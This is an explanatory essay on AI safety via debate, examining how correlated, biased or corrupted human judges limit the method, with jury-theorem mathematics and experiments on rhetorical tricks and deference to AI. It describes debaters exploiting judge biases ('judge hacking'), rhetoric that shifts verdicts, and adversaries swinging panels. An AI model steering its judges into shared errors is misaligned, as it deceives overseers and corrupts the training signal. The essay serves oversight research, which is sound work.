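# AI safety debate when human judges err together

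## What is AI safety debate, and what does it assume about its judges?

AI safety debate is a proposed method for training AI systems that know more than the people who supervise them. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the training process rewards the winning system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that systems trained this way would learn to answer truthfully, because an opponent would have a reason to expose anything false. Whether that hope is justified depends a good deal on the judges, particularly on whether different judges tend to make the same mistakes.

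Debate is one response to scalable oversight, the wider problem of how to reward an AI system correctly for work that people cannot check. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that human judgement enters at every stage of training a modern system to behave as people want, from choosing the data to auditing the system. This works as long as people can tell good work from bad. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) research agenda, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Those judges can only reward code that looks right.

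### Judging an argument instead of an answer

People can often follow an argument that they could not have produced. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the game of Go. Only a very strong player can tell whether a move from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is a good one. But if a second copy of the program replies with a countermove and the two copies play to the end, a novice can count the score. The full justification for the original move is an enormous tree of possible games, and the single game played by two strong players is evidence about the whole tree.

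A debate in ordinary language needs a person to decide who won, whereas in Go the rules settle it. The paper's other example is closer to this kind of debate. Someone asks where to go on vacation, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point, but can weigh both once the debaters raise them.

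Irving and Askell (2019) say in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a debate is useful only if the judge can check at least some of the facts. For example, two debaters could argue forever about the result of a coin toss that the judge never saw.

### The debate game

In the simplest version of the game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads everything and decides who won. The reward is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each learns to maximise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues suggested instructing the judge to choose whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". Because human time is expensive, they also expected developers to train a separate model to predict human verdicts and to let that model judge most of the debates. After training,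 the system can give its answer without a debate.

The reward is zero-sum because if the judge could reward both debaters for seeming honest, they could agree on the same lie and both be rewarded. In the original game, the debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. In experiments, however, the experimenters usually assign the true answer to one debater and a false answer to the other, then see which side wins.

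Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it but nobody opposes it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but changed little with consultancy, from 51.25% to 48.75%. The opponent therefore seems to help, at least on the unfamiliar scientific and technical topics in that experiment. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) have also used debate to train language models on mathematics tasks, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), although the judge there was another language model.

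### Narrowing a dispute to one question

For larger questions, the debaters can use recursive debate, breaking a claim into smaller claims and pursuing only one at each step. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, but adding up a list works the same way and is easier to follow.

Suppose that a judge must decide the sum of the list 12, 7, 30, 5, 21, 9, 14, 2 but has no time to add it up. The sum is 100. One debater, Alice, claims that it is 110, and the other, Bob, disputes this. Alice must now give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the subtotals must add up to 110, so at least one of them must be false. She gives 54 for the first half, which is correct, and 56 for the second, which actually comes to 46. Bob challenges the 56. Alice splits it into 40 for the fifth and sixth numbers and 16 for the last two. Bob challenges the 40. Alice says that the fifth number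 is 21 and the sixth is 19. Bob challenges the 19, and the judge looks at the list, sees that the sixth number is 9, and rules for Bob.

The judge has checked three small additions and read one number. With a million numbers, the debaters would need about twenty rounds of halving, but the judge would still read only one number. If Alice had said 100 at the start, Bob could not have won, because she could have given true subtotals in every round, whichever half he chose.

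A leaf question is a small question at the end of a chain of argument, such as "Is the sixth number 19?", which the judge answers directly. Few real disputes divide so neatly into small questions. Irving and colleagues were confident about the procedure where considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but unsure whether it gives the right result in general.

### The judge as an oracle

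To prove anything about debate, theorists need a way to write down what the judge contributes. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, written at UK AISI, models the people who answer leaf questions as a human oracle, H. An oracle in computer science is a black box that a procedure can consult. This one takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers:

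H : X → ΔY

Here X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. H outputs a distribution because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. For example, given a smudged 9, H might return "9" with probability 0.95 and "4" with probability 0.05.

The second ingredient is the verifier computation, M, the full procedure of asking H every relevant question. For the list above, M has H read all eight numbers and then adds them. For a disputed piece of research, M would be too large to run. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes it as laying out every possible argument and counterargument and consulting a judge, or a model that imitates one, at the end of every path. A debate follows a single path and, if the debaters play well, arrives at the answer M would have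 given.

The case for debate therefore rests on two claims, which Buhl and colleagues keep separate. The first is that the debate reproduces M's output, and the second is that M's output is true. A theorem about the game can support the first claim. The second depends partly on what H returns at the leaves. If H misreads one of the eight numbers, M gets the sum wrong, and a debate that perfectly reproduces M's output will give the same wrong sum.

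### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

The central premise of debate, as Irving and colleagues put it, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. A lie has to fit with the facts around it, and a capable opponent can look for where it doesn't. They tested the premise informally with a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal only one pixel. Among players who knew the game, lying was extremely difficult.

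But to refute a lie in this game is to get the judge to accept the refutation. The mathematics makes this plain. Replace the judge for a moment with a function H that returns 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob, and let each of them make one statement about a question q. Alice can win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

that is, when there is some statement x such that no reply y from Bob turns the judge. Truth does not appear in the formula, only H does. Irving and colleagues proved that, with a suitable fast algorithm as the judge, perfect play in longer debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. The algorithm in that proof does its small job correctly every time. A person might not.

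Irving and Askell ran into this when they tried a few informal debates on theoretical computer science. In one, a layperson who was present throughout picked the liar because they misunderstood what the question was. The honest debater could have corrected the misunderstanding, but didn't because they did not know what the judge was thinking.

The only experiment in the 2018 paper shows something similar with an image classifier, not a person, as the judge. Two debaters took turns revealing a total of six pixels of a handwritten digit, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one chosen in advance. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, the true digit won 88.9% of the time, which is good evidence for the premise. But the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9 (a 5 could often pass for an 8), while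 the classifier's errors on random pixels were more scattered. Irving and colleagues suspected the cause was the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels, which kept an honest debater from showing blank paper where an 8 would have ink.

Irving and Askell think debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Judges who give up a bias when a debater points it out will reach better verdicts than before, but judges who like to hear the bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. Irving and Askell guess that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they call this only an intuition, and the threshold could differ widely from question to question.

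### Three ways for a judge to be wrong

A random error is a mistake that varies from one judgement to the next. Someone timing runners by hand presses the stopwatch slightly early on one lap and slightly late on another, but the average over many laps is about right. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, because the mistaken verdicts don't push the debaters in any consistent direction. A random error can still decide a single debate, as when the judge misreads the sixth number and Alice wins.

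A shared error, which the literature mostly calls systematic error, is a mistake that most judges make on the same question. As an example, Irving and Askell cite a hiring experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés in response to real job advertisements, randomly giving them white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name changed the chance of a response even when everything else was identical. Asking another employer for a second opinion on the same résumé would have done little to guard against this bias.

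Contamination means that an adversary controls some fraction of the judges or their judgements and can choose those judgements freely. For example, a restaurant owner who buys a tenth of the restaurant's online reviews has contaminated its rating. The bought reviews need not resemble the mistakes that honest diners make.

Whether a majority vote can correct wrong verdicts depends on whether the contamination falls on judges or on questions. Suppose 100 judges each answer the same 100 questions, and 1,000 of their 10,000 verdicts are wrong. If the wrong verdicts all come from ten judges who were bribed to answer everything falsely, the other ninety outvote them on every question. If instead all 100 judges are wrong on the same ten questions, the error rate is still 10%, but the judges are unanimous on those ten, and the votes don't distinguish them from the other ninety. Irving's working assumption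 about H is of this second kind. It limits the fraction of questions that H gets wrong to ε and allows that nobody knows which questions they are. Even without a briber, an analyst who cannot predict where people's shared errors lie can treat them as though an adversary had placed them.

In a comment on Irving's essay, Roger Dearnaley observed that some of the conditions that make people err produce mostly random mistakes, while others, such as manipulation by flattery, can produce very predictable ones. This complicates the picture of H as a fixed function, because the debaters write much of what the judge reads.

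### Biases that persist across time and across judges

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, another part of the Institute's research agenda, states that human judges display many systematic biases and that these are "highly correlated across time and across different judges". The Institute offers this as a starting point for research and gives no measurements, but it fits what psychologists have found. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), for instance, cites evidence that even trained judges show anchoring, in which a number heard early pulls later estimates towards it, and hindsight bias, in which an outcome seems more predictable once it is known.

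If a judge's bias persists over time, asking the same judge again later produces the same wrong answer, and longer training does not remove the bias because every repetition rewards the same mistake. If other people share the bias, replacing the judge does not help either. Voudouris (2026) warned in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk about debate, that pooling their verdicts could amplify the error. Debaters that learn only from winning also have an incentive to steer judges towards these mistakes, which is known as judge hacking.

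UK AISI made the statement while discussing a different worry, that an AI system might make people overconfident in a claim by supporting it with many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source. Answers to leaf questions can have the same problem. An argument with five separate supports looks safe against one wrong answer at a leaf, but if a single bias misleads H on all five, the extra supports add nothing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for AI safety research itself, much of which consists of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper argues that existing oversight methods, including debate, may not work for such tasks because they have no good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

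Buhl and colleagues allow judges to share some error, as long as it stays within a bound. They do not yet know how low that bound would have to be, and they expect that securing good enough human judgement will be one of the hardest parts of any safety argument based on debate.

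## Why does adding judges not remove an error they share?

Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates back to 1785, makes precise the idea that judges can correct each other's mistakes. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each voter has the same probability p of picking the right answer, and p is above one half (the competence condition). The voters are also independent, so learning whether one of them is right doesn't change the probability that another is. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right increases as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

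If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such judges, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Even if each judge is right only 60% of the time, a majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time.

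Adding judges helps when p, each judge's chance of being right, is above one half, because the share of right votes in a large panel settles near p. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) describes this result as resting on "a knife's edge", since adding judges makes the majority less accurate when p is below one half. If three judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel of such judges is almost always wrong.

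For most questions, it is easy enough to believe that judges are competent, but much harder to believe that they are independent. Keeping them apart, so that nobody hears another opinion before voting, isn't enough to make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes, because they have read the same witness reports, learned the same methods, or sat in the same noisy room. If one judge gets a question wrong, it becomes more likely that one of these common causes was misleading, and so more likely that the next judge got it wrong too.

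### How many judges is a panel worth?

One way to measure the damage is to ask how much the panel's average vote still varies by chance. Score each judge 1 for a right vote and 0 for a wrong one. A single score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Suppose that every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. The covariance of each pair is then ρp(1 − p). The variance of the average is the sum of the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

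Var(average) = [n p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) ρ p(1 − p)] / n² = p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For m independent judges, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, a hundred judges count as 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent judges. As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no panel counts as more than 5. The table gives other values.

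| Judges on the panel | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Ceiling | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

The formula comes from survey sampling. Kohli (2026) applied it in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* to nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 configurations of model judges were equivalent to about 2.6.

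Kohli also estimated the figure for people, using datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item. Ten human labels counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 and a ceiling of about 6 to 12 independent labels. Both the count and the ceiling are probably too high, because Kohli took the majority of the 100 labels as the right answer, so errors shared by a majority were counted as correct.

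### What the effective number leaves out

It is tempting to put n_eff into Condorcet's theorem and read off how often the majority will be right, but a correlation between pairs doesn't determine that. What it does give is a lower bound, which Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 and which Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate. For judges with equal competence above one half and equal correlation, the bound comes to

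P(majority right) ≥ (p − ½)² / [p(1 − p)/n_eff + (p − ½)²]

For a hundred independent judges with p = 0.7, this bound guarantees that the majority is right at least 95% of the time. With a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the guarantee falls to about 48%, which is worse than the 70% of a single judge. The panel may do much better than this, because Arrhenius and Markström point out that the bound is sometimes far below the true value. It uses only pairwise correlations and ignores how larger groups of judges err together. Kaniovski (2008) found a family of distributions for which correlation has no effect on a jury's accuracy. In another of Kaniovski's results, enlarging a positively correlated jury makes it worse up to a certain size and better after that.

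Under Ladha's theorem, Condorcet's conclusion still holds in some cases. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a general version, in which a large group still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the group grows. This could happen if each voter shares opinions with a few friends and the network of friendships is not too dense. But adding judges does not shrink the average covariance caused by a bias that nearly everyone has, because the thousandth judge is as likely to share it as the second.

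### Trap questions

Suppose that nine questions in ten are ordinary, and judges are right about them 80% of the time. The tenth is a trap question that misleads most people, and judges are right about it only 20% of the time. On any given question, the judges err independently of one another. A single judge is then right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time.

| Judges on the panel | Majority right on ordinary questions | Majority right on trap questions | Majority right overall |
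|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 81.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 88.4% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 0% | approaches 90% |

Adding judges makes the panel nearly perfect on ordinary questions but nearly always wrong on trap questions. Overall accuracy improves, but only up to 90%, the share of questions that are ordinary.

The correlation between two judges in this model is about 0.17, so a panel of any size counts as at most about six independent judges. That fits the result fairly well, since five independent judges who were each right 74% of the time would reach 89%, and seven would reach 92%. The correlation would be the same if the trap questions were replaced with merely difficult ones, so that judges were right 56% of the time on half the questions and 92% on the other half. A single judge would still be right 74% of the time, and the effective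 number of judges would still be about six. But the majority vote of a very large panel would approach 100% accuracy, because there would be no question that most judges got wrong.

The share of questions that most judges get wrong limits how accurate a very large panel can be, and a correlation coefficient alone isn't enough to calculate that share. To find out whether a bigger panel would help, someone would have to take questions with known answers and count those that fewer than half the judges got right.

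The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general theorem about the accuracy of groups of judges. The theorem doesn't assume that judges are competent in every circumstance, only that circumstances which favour the truth are at least as common as equally strong ones which mislead. As the group grows, its accuracy rises towards the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they push neither way. The encyclopedia also explains why independence and competence are hard to assume together. To treat votes as independent, one has to hold fixed everything that influences all the judges. But in some of the resulting situations people are usually wrong, so the competence condition fails.

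The 90% in the table also depends on traps making up only a tenth of the questions the panel sees. If the panel sees only traps, a single judge is right 20% of the time and the majority vote of a very large panel is almost never right, so adding judges makes the result worse. This matters for debate because the debaters have considerable influence over which questions reach the judge.

### When everyone reads the same transcript

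A panel can also be wrong even when all its members reason well. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the hair and reasonably concludes that its owner was there. Adding jurors would not correct the error, because they would draw the same conclusion from the same hair.

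In Condorcet's model, each vote is a separate clue to what happened. In Dietrich and List's model, the facts influence the shared evidence, which in turn influences the votes. The votes are independent once the evidence is fixed, but not when only the facts are fixed. If you knew that the defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would suspect that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too.

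Dietrich and List define a juror's competence by comparison with an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but doesn't know the facts. They assume that, whatever the evidence, each juror has a better than even chance of agreeing with the ideal observer. They prove that as the jury grows, the majority's verdict becomes almost certain to match the ideal observer's. The probability that the verdict is right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

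The difference is large even for a twelve-person jury. Suppose that guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, and that all twelve jurors vote to convict. If the jurors are independent in Condorcet's sense and each is right 70% of the time, the odds of guilt are (0.7/0.3)¹², or about 26,000 to 1. Suppose instead that they all saw the same evidence, that such evidence points the wrong way one time in ten, and that each juror has a 70% chance of reading it as the ideal observer would. The odds are then only about 9 to 1, a probability of about 90%. A court that required 95% confidence could never convict, and Dietrich and List remark that in such a case even a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough.

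A debate transcript is shared evidence of this kind. Every judge reads the same arguments, so if the honest debater overlooked the decisive objection, no judge reads it. Extra judges can average out careless reading, but they can't supply an objection that neither debater raised. A better opponent might raise it. Giving each judge a different debate would also bring the panel closer to Condorcet's model, but only if the debates differed in substance. Two copies of the same AI system might well omit the same objection every time.

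Dietrich and List assume that most jurors read any evidence correctly, which is generous because it rules out trap questions. Real judges could fail either because the transcript would mislead even an ideal reader, or because it misleads most people despite containing everything an ideal reader needs. The second might happen when the false argument is more fluent, for example, and the panel's accuracy could then be well below Dietrich and List's limit.

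### Corrupted judges

So far the judges have all been sincere. Suppose now that an adversary controls a share c of the panel and makes those judges vote for the wrong answer every time. (This is a share of judges, whereas ε in Irving's assumption about the human oracle is a share of questions.) The remaining judges are independent, and each is right with probability p. In a large panel, the share of right votes settles near (1 − c)p, so the majority is right only if

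(1 − c)p > ½, or equivalently c < 1 − 1/(2p)

If honest judges are always right, the panel can tolerate any corrupted minority. If each honest judge is right with probability p = 0.7, it can tolerate only about 29% corrupted judges, and if p = 0.6, only about 17%. For example, in a panel of 100 with p = 0.7 and 20 corrupted judges, the 80 honest ones cast about 56 right votes, so the right answer usually wins. With 30 corrupted judges, the 70 honest ones cast about 49 right votes, so the wrong answer wins slightly more often than not.

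Corruption and shared error also make each other worse. If a shared bias leaves only 55% of the honest judges correct on a question, an adversary who controls about 9% of the panel can swing the majority to the wrong answer.

A different voting rule would not help much. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) considers an adversary who can change k votes after everyone has voted. According to its result, among two-candidate rules that let each candidate win in half of the possible vote combinations, majority voting has the fewest combinations in which the adversary can change the winner.

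At the threshold, the votes also stop carrying any information. If p = 0.7 and the adversary controls two sevenths of the panel (just under 29%), the honest judges give the right answer 0.7 × 5/7 of all the votes, or exactly half. The corrupted judges and the mistaken honest judges give the other half to the wrong answer. The split is even whichever answer is right, so counting the votes can't show which one it is. An adversary with a larger share can produce the same split by letting some of its judges vote correctly. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion for networks in which each sensor reports a single bit and an attacker has reprogrammed some of the sensors. Above a certain fraction of reprogrammed sensors, the centre that collects the reports can't use them at all.

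### What better aggregation can fix

Statisticians usually study this sort of problem with a model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. In Huber's contamination model, each observation comes from a well-behaved distribution P with probability 1 − c, and from some other distribution Q with probability c:

(1 − c)P + cQ

Q is unrestricted, so it can represent noise, a typing error or a deliberate attack. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the observations that someone would have to corrupt to move the estimate as far as they liked. Suppose four of five judges score an argument 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the fifth types 700 instead of 7. The mean is now 145.6, while the median is still 7. One bad score can move the mean any distance, however many scores there are, so the mean's breakdown point falls towards zero as the panel grows. The median's breakdown point is about half, which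 is the highest possible for any estimate that shifts with the data when every score shifts by the same amount.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, apply Huber's model to panels of language models that score answers on several qualities at once. They prove that any amount of contamination can bias the mean without limit, however many judges there are. They replace the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. In their experiments, the geometric median did better than the mean when they corrupted some of the scores in a biased way, but worse when the judges were merely imprecise.

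Scoring from 0 to 10 limits how large a bias can be, but a limited bias can still do harm. If a tenth of the judges always give 0 to an argument that deserves 8, the mean is 0.8 too low on average, whether there are ten judges or ten thousand. Replacing the mean with the median is therefore an easy improvement for panels that give scores.

When a panel only picks a winner, replacing the majority vote with the median changes nothing. If 1 stands for Alice and 0 for Bob, the median of the votes is the majority verdict. Majority voting is therefore already the robust method, but the 29% limit for judges with p = 0.7 still applies. This limit is lower than the median's breakdown point of one half because honest judges are wrong 30% of the time, and their mistaken votes also count toward a wrong verdict.

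These guarantees also hold only if the corruption is reasonably spread out across questions. When judges fail independently, the probability that far more of them than usual fail on the same question shrinks exponentially as the panel grows. When their failures are correlated, Acharya and colleagues can prove only a bound that improves with the effective number of judges, which soon stops growing as more judges are added. A panel with an average contamination of 10% may still face some questions on which most of its members fail.

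Weighting the votes can help if some judges are better than others. If the judges are independent and each judge's probability p of being right is known, the best rule gives each judge a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of five experts whose probabilities of being right are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A simple majority is right 82% of the time, but with the best weights, the strongest expert outvotes the other four together, and accuracy rises to 90%. A judge who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so a bribed judge who always voted wrongly would become useful once someone noticed. But noticing requires a record of past votes on questions with known answers, and a careful adversary would have its judges vote honestly on those.

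However, weighting judges by accuracy does not help with trap questions. In the model above, every judge is right 74% of the time, so they all get the same weight and the result is again a simple majority. Kohli's experiment supports this. The majority of its nine models was right 72% of the time on the main dataset, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, established methods of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap on each, except for one that helped on one dataset and did harm on another.

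In the trap-question model, no rule that uses only the votes can do better than a simple majority. Suppose a very large panel splits 80 to 20 in favour of A, and A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand. Either the question is ordinary and A is right, or it is a trap and B is right. The split is the same in both cases, and ordinary questions are nine times as common, so the best guess is A, which is right 90% of the time. To do better, whoever runs the panel needs some other way to tell which questions are traps.

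## Do people judging AI debates share errors, and can a debater trigger them?

Since extra judges do harm on trap questions, it matters how common these questions are and whether a debater can turn an ordinary question into one. Experiments with human judges provide evidence on both points. None directly measures how strongly judges' errors are correlated, but their figures allow rough estimates. The experiments suggest that people do share errors, that rhetoric can shift verdicts modestly, and that an opposing argument sometimes reverses the shift.

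### Rhetorical tricks in detective stories

Gefei Liu and colleagues, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater's rhetoric can change a verdict. They had language models debate who committed the crime in four short detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each set out facts in a first speech, argued in a second and rebutted in a third. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of four tricks, leaving the opponent's speeches unchanged. Each story had one unaltered debate, plus two versions of each trick on each side, for 68 debates in total.

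The results cover 369 people recruited online, who each read a single debate without seeing the original story and chose the side they thought was accusing the culprit. Of the 297 whose debate contained a trick, 58.6% sided with the debater who used it. Each story had as many tricks on one side as on the other, so this figure would be about 50% if the tricks had no effect. Liu and colleagues estimate the shift toward the debater using the trick at 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

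| Trick | What the debater did | Shift toward that debater | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built its later speeches around the facts it had opened with | 9.2 points | 0.105 |
| Fallacies | Relied on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | 0.201 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 points | 0.201 |
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and added a supporting reason | 11.1 points | 0.052 |

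No single trick had a statistically significant effect, and the smallest p-value was 0.21 after correction for four tests. This is not surprising, because only 72 to 76 people read each kind of trick. The four estimates also don't differ reliably, so the experiment is evidence that the tricks work as a group, but it doesn't show which works best. The verbosity result is also hard to interpret, because a judge swayed by an additional reason isn't necessarily biased.

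A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the trick, because the opponent's speeches were the same whether or not the trick was there. In a real debate, an opponent could point out that a rival was offering a false choice or that the jargon added nothing. The 8.6 points therefore measure how well judges resist rhetoric without help, but debate is supposed to work because the opponent helps them.

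Liu and colleagues also screened the debates, keeping a rewritten one only if it moved at least one of six language models toward the side with the trick and moved none away. Unscreened rhetoric would probably have had less effect on people. I think this objection is somewhat weakened by the fact that a debater rewarded for winning would also keep whatever moved its judge. But the models used the tricks because they were instructed to, so the experiment doesn't show that a debater would discover them by itself.

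Detective stories are also written to mislead. Liu and colleagues chose as the innocent suspect whoever readers of a mystery website had most suspected, and their judges found the culprit only about 52% of the time overall. Rhetoric might sway people less on questions where they have firmer knowledge.

Only 30% of those who read a trick correctly identified the side using it. They sided with the side using the trick 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This difference may not mean that recognising a trick protects a judge, because people were asked to identify the side after giving their verdict and may have been readier to see bias in a side they had already rejected. Those who identified the right side were also no better at finding the culprit. Even people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

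### Stories that most people got wrong

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any trick. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the unaltered debates, at 75% against 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. However, the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so one pair of stories may have been harder than the other.

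Accuracy varied by story. Liu and colleagues analysed the explanations 242 people gave for their verdicts. Among these people, 72% were right about *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, 66% about *The Diamond Necklace*, 51% about *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* and 29% about *The Missing Briefcase*. A large panel would almost certainly have accused the wrong person of taking the briefcase.

The remedy depends on whether order or plot is to blame. If it is order, half the panel could read a version in which the other side opens, and the bias would roughly cancel. If the plot itself misleads people, changing the order won't help.

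*The Diamond Necklace* shows how people who never meet can make the same mistake. Heel marks in the carpet point to the culprit, but another guest, a colonel, has a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence, 29 were right. Only 4 of the other 16 were right, and many of those who were wrong had focused on the colonel's pockets.

The spread of accuracy across the four stories corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.1 between the errors of two people judging the same story. Kohli's figures for human labellers imply a range of 0.08 to 0.16, which includes this value. But four stories are far too few to estimate the correlation reliably, and different readers of the same story saw different versions of the debate.

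### What a small shift does to a large panel

Suppose 54% of people would judge a certain debate correctly, and a trick by the false side lowers this by 8.6 points, to 45.4%. The loss in accuracy is modest for a single judge, but it grows with panel size when the panel's members all read the same debate and vote independently.

| Judges on the panel | Majority right without the trick | Majority right with the trick |
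|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 45.4% |
| 11 | 61% | 38% |
| 101 | 79% | 18% |
| 1,001 | 99.4% | 0.2% |

With 1,001 judges, the majority goes from almost surely right to almost surely wrong. A large panel's verdict depends only on the average, so the trick has the same effect whether it sways everyone slightly or wins over only one person in twelve. If the shift were only 2.9 points, the bottom of the confidence interval, 51.1% of people would still judge correctly, and the majority of 1,001 would be right about 76% of the time.

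The example also depends on the share of people who would judge correctly starting close to one half. If that share is 70%, the same trick lowers it to 61.4%, and a large panel is still almost certain to be right. A shift of 8.6 points can reverse the verdict of a very large panel only on questions that between 50% and 58.6% of people would otherwise get right.

If we take the accuracy figures for the four stories at face value, a large panel would still be right about the quarterback and the necklace despite such a trick, and would be wrong about the briefcase even without it. The trick would change the verdict only on the leprechaun's trophy, where accuracy was 51%. Nobody has measured how many questions in realistic debates are this close. There may be a fair number, since people have little need for a debate on questions they find easy.

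### Deferring to the same AI

A debater may not need rhetoric if the judges already trust it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied what people do when they know an AI is usually right. They first reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. One explanation was that people had cross-examined the model and caught its mistakes.

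Recchia and colleagues suspect that on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted what the model told them. This approach works only while people know things that the model doesn't. In the transcripts, people took an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. This evidence is indirect, because harder questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also did not appear on a second task about long stories.

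If judges defer to the same AI, they share its mistakes. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and people could consult a language model that had got exactly three of their four questions right when asked directly. Those who simply talked to the model were right 69% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by copying its original answers.

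In the extended version of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that when the model had initially got a question wrong, people answered it correctly in only 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. On a typical question of this kind, a large panel would have accepted the model's wrong answer.

The main experiment gave people more opportunity to catch the AI's errors. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

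After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their written explanations suggest that many had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as confirmation. The suggested research questions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Where the AI was wrong, experts thought only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

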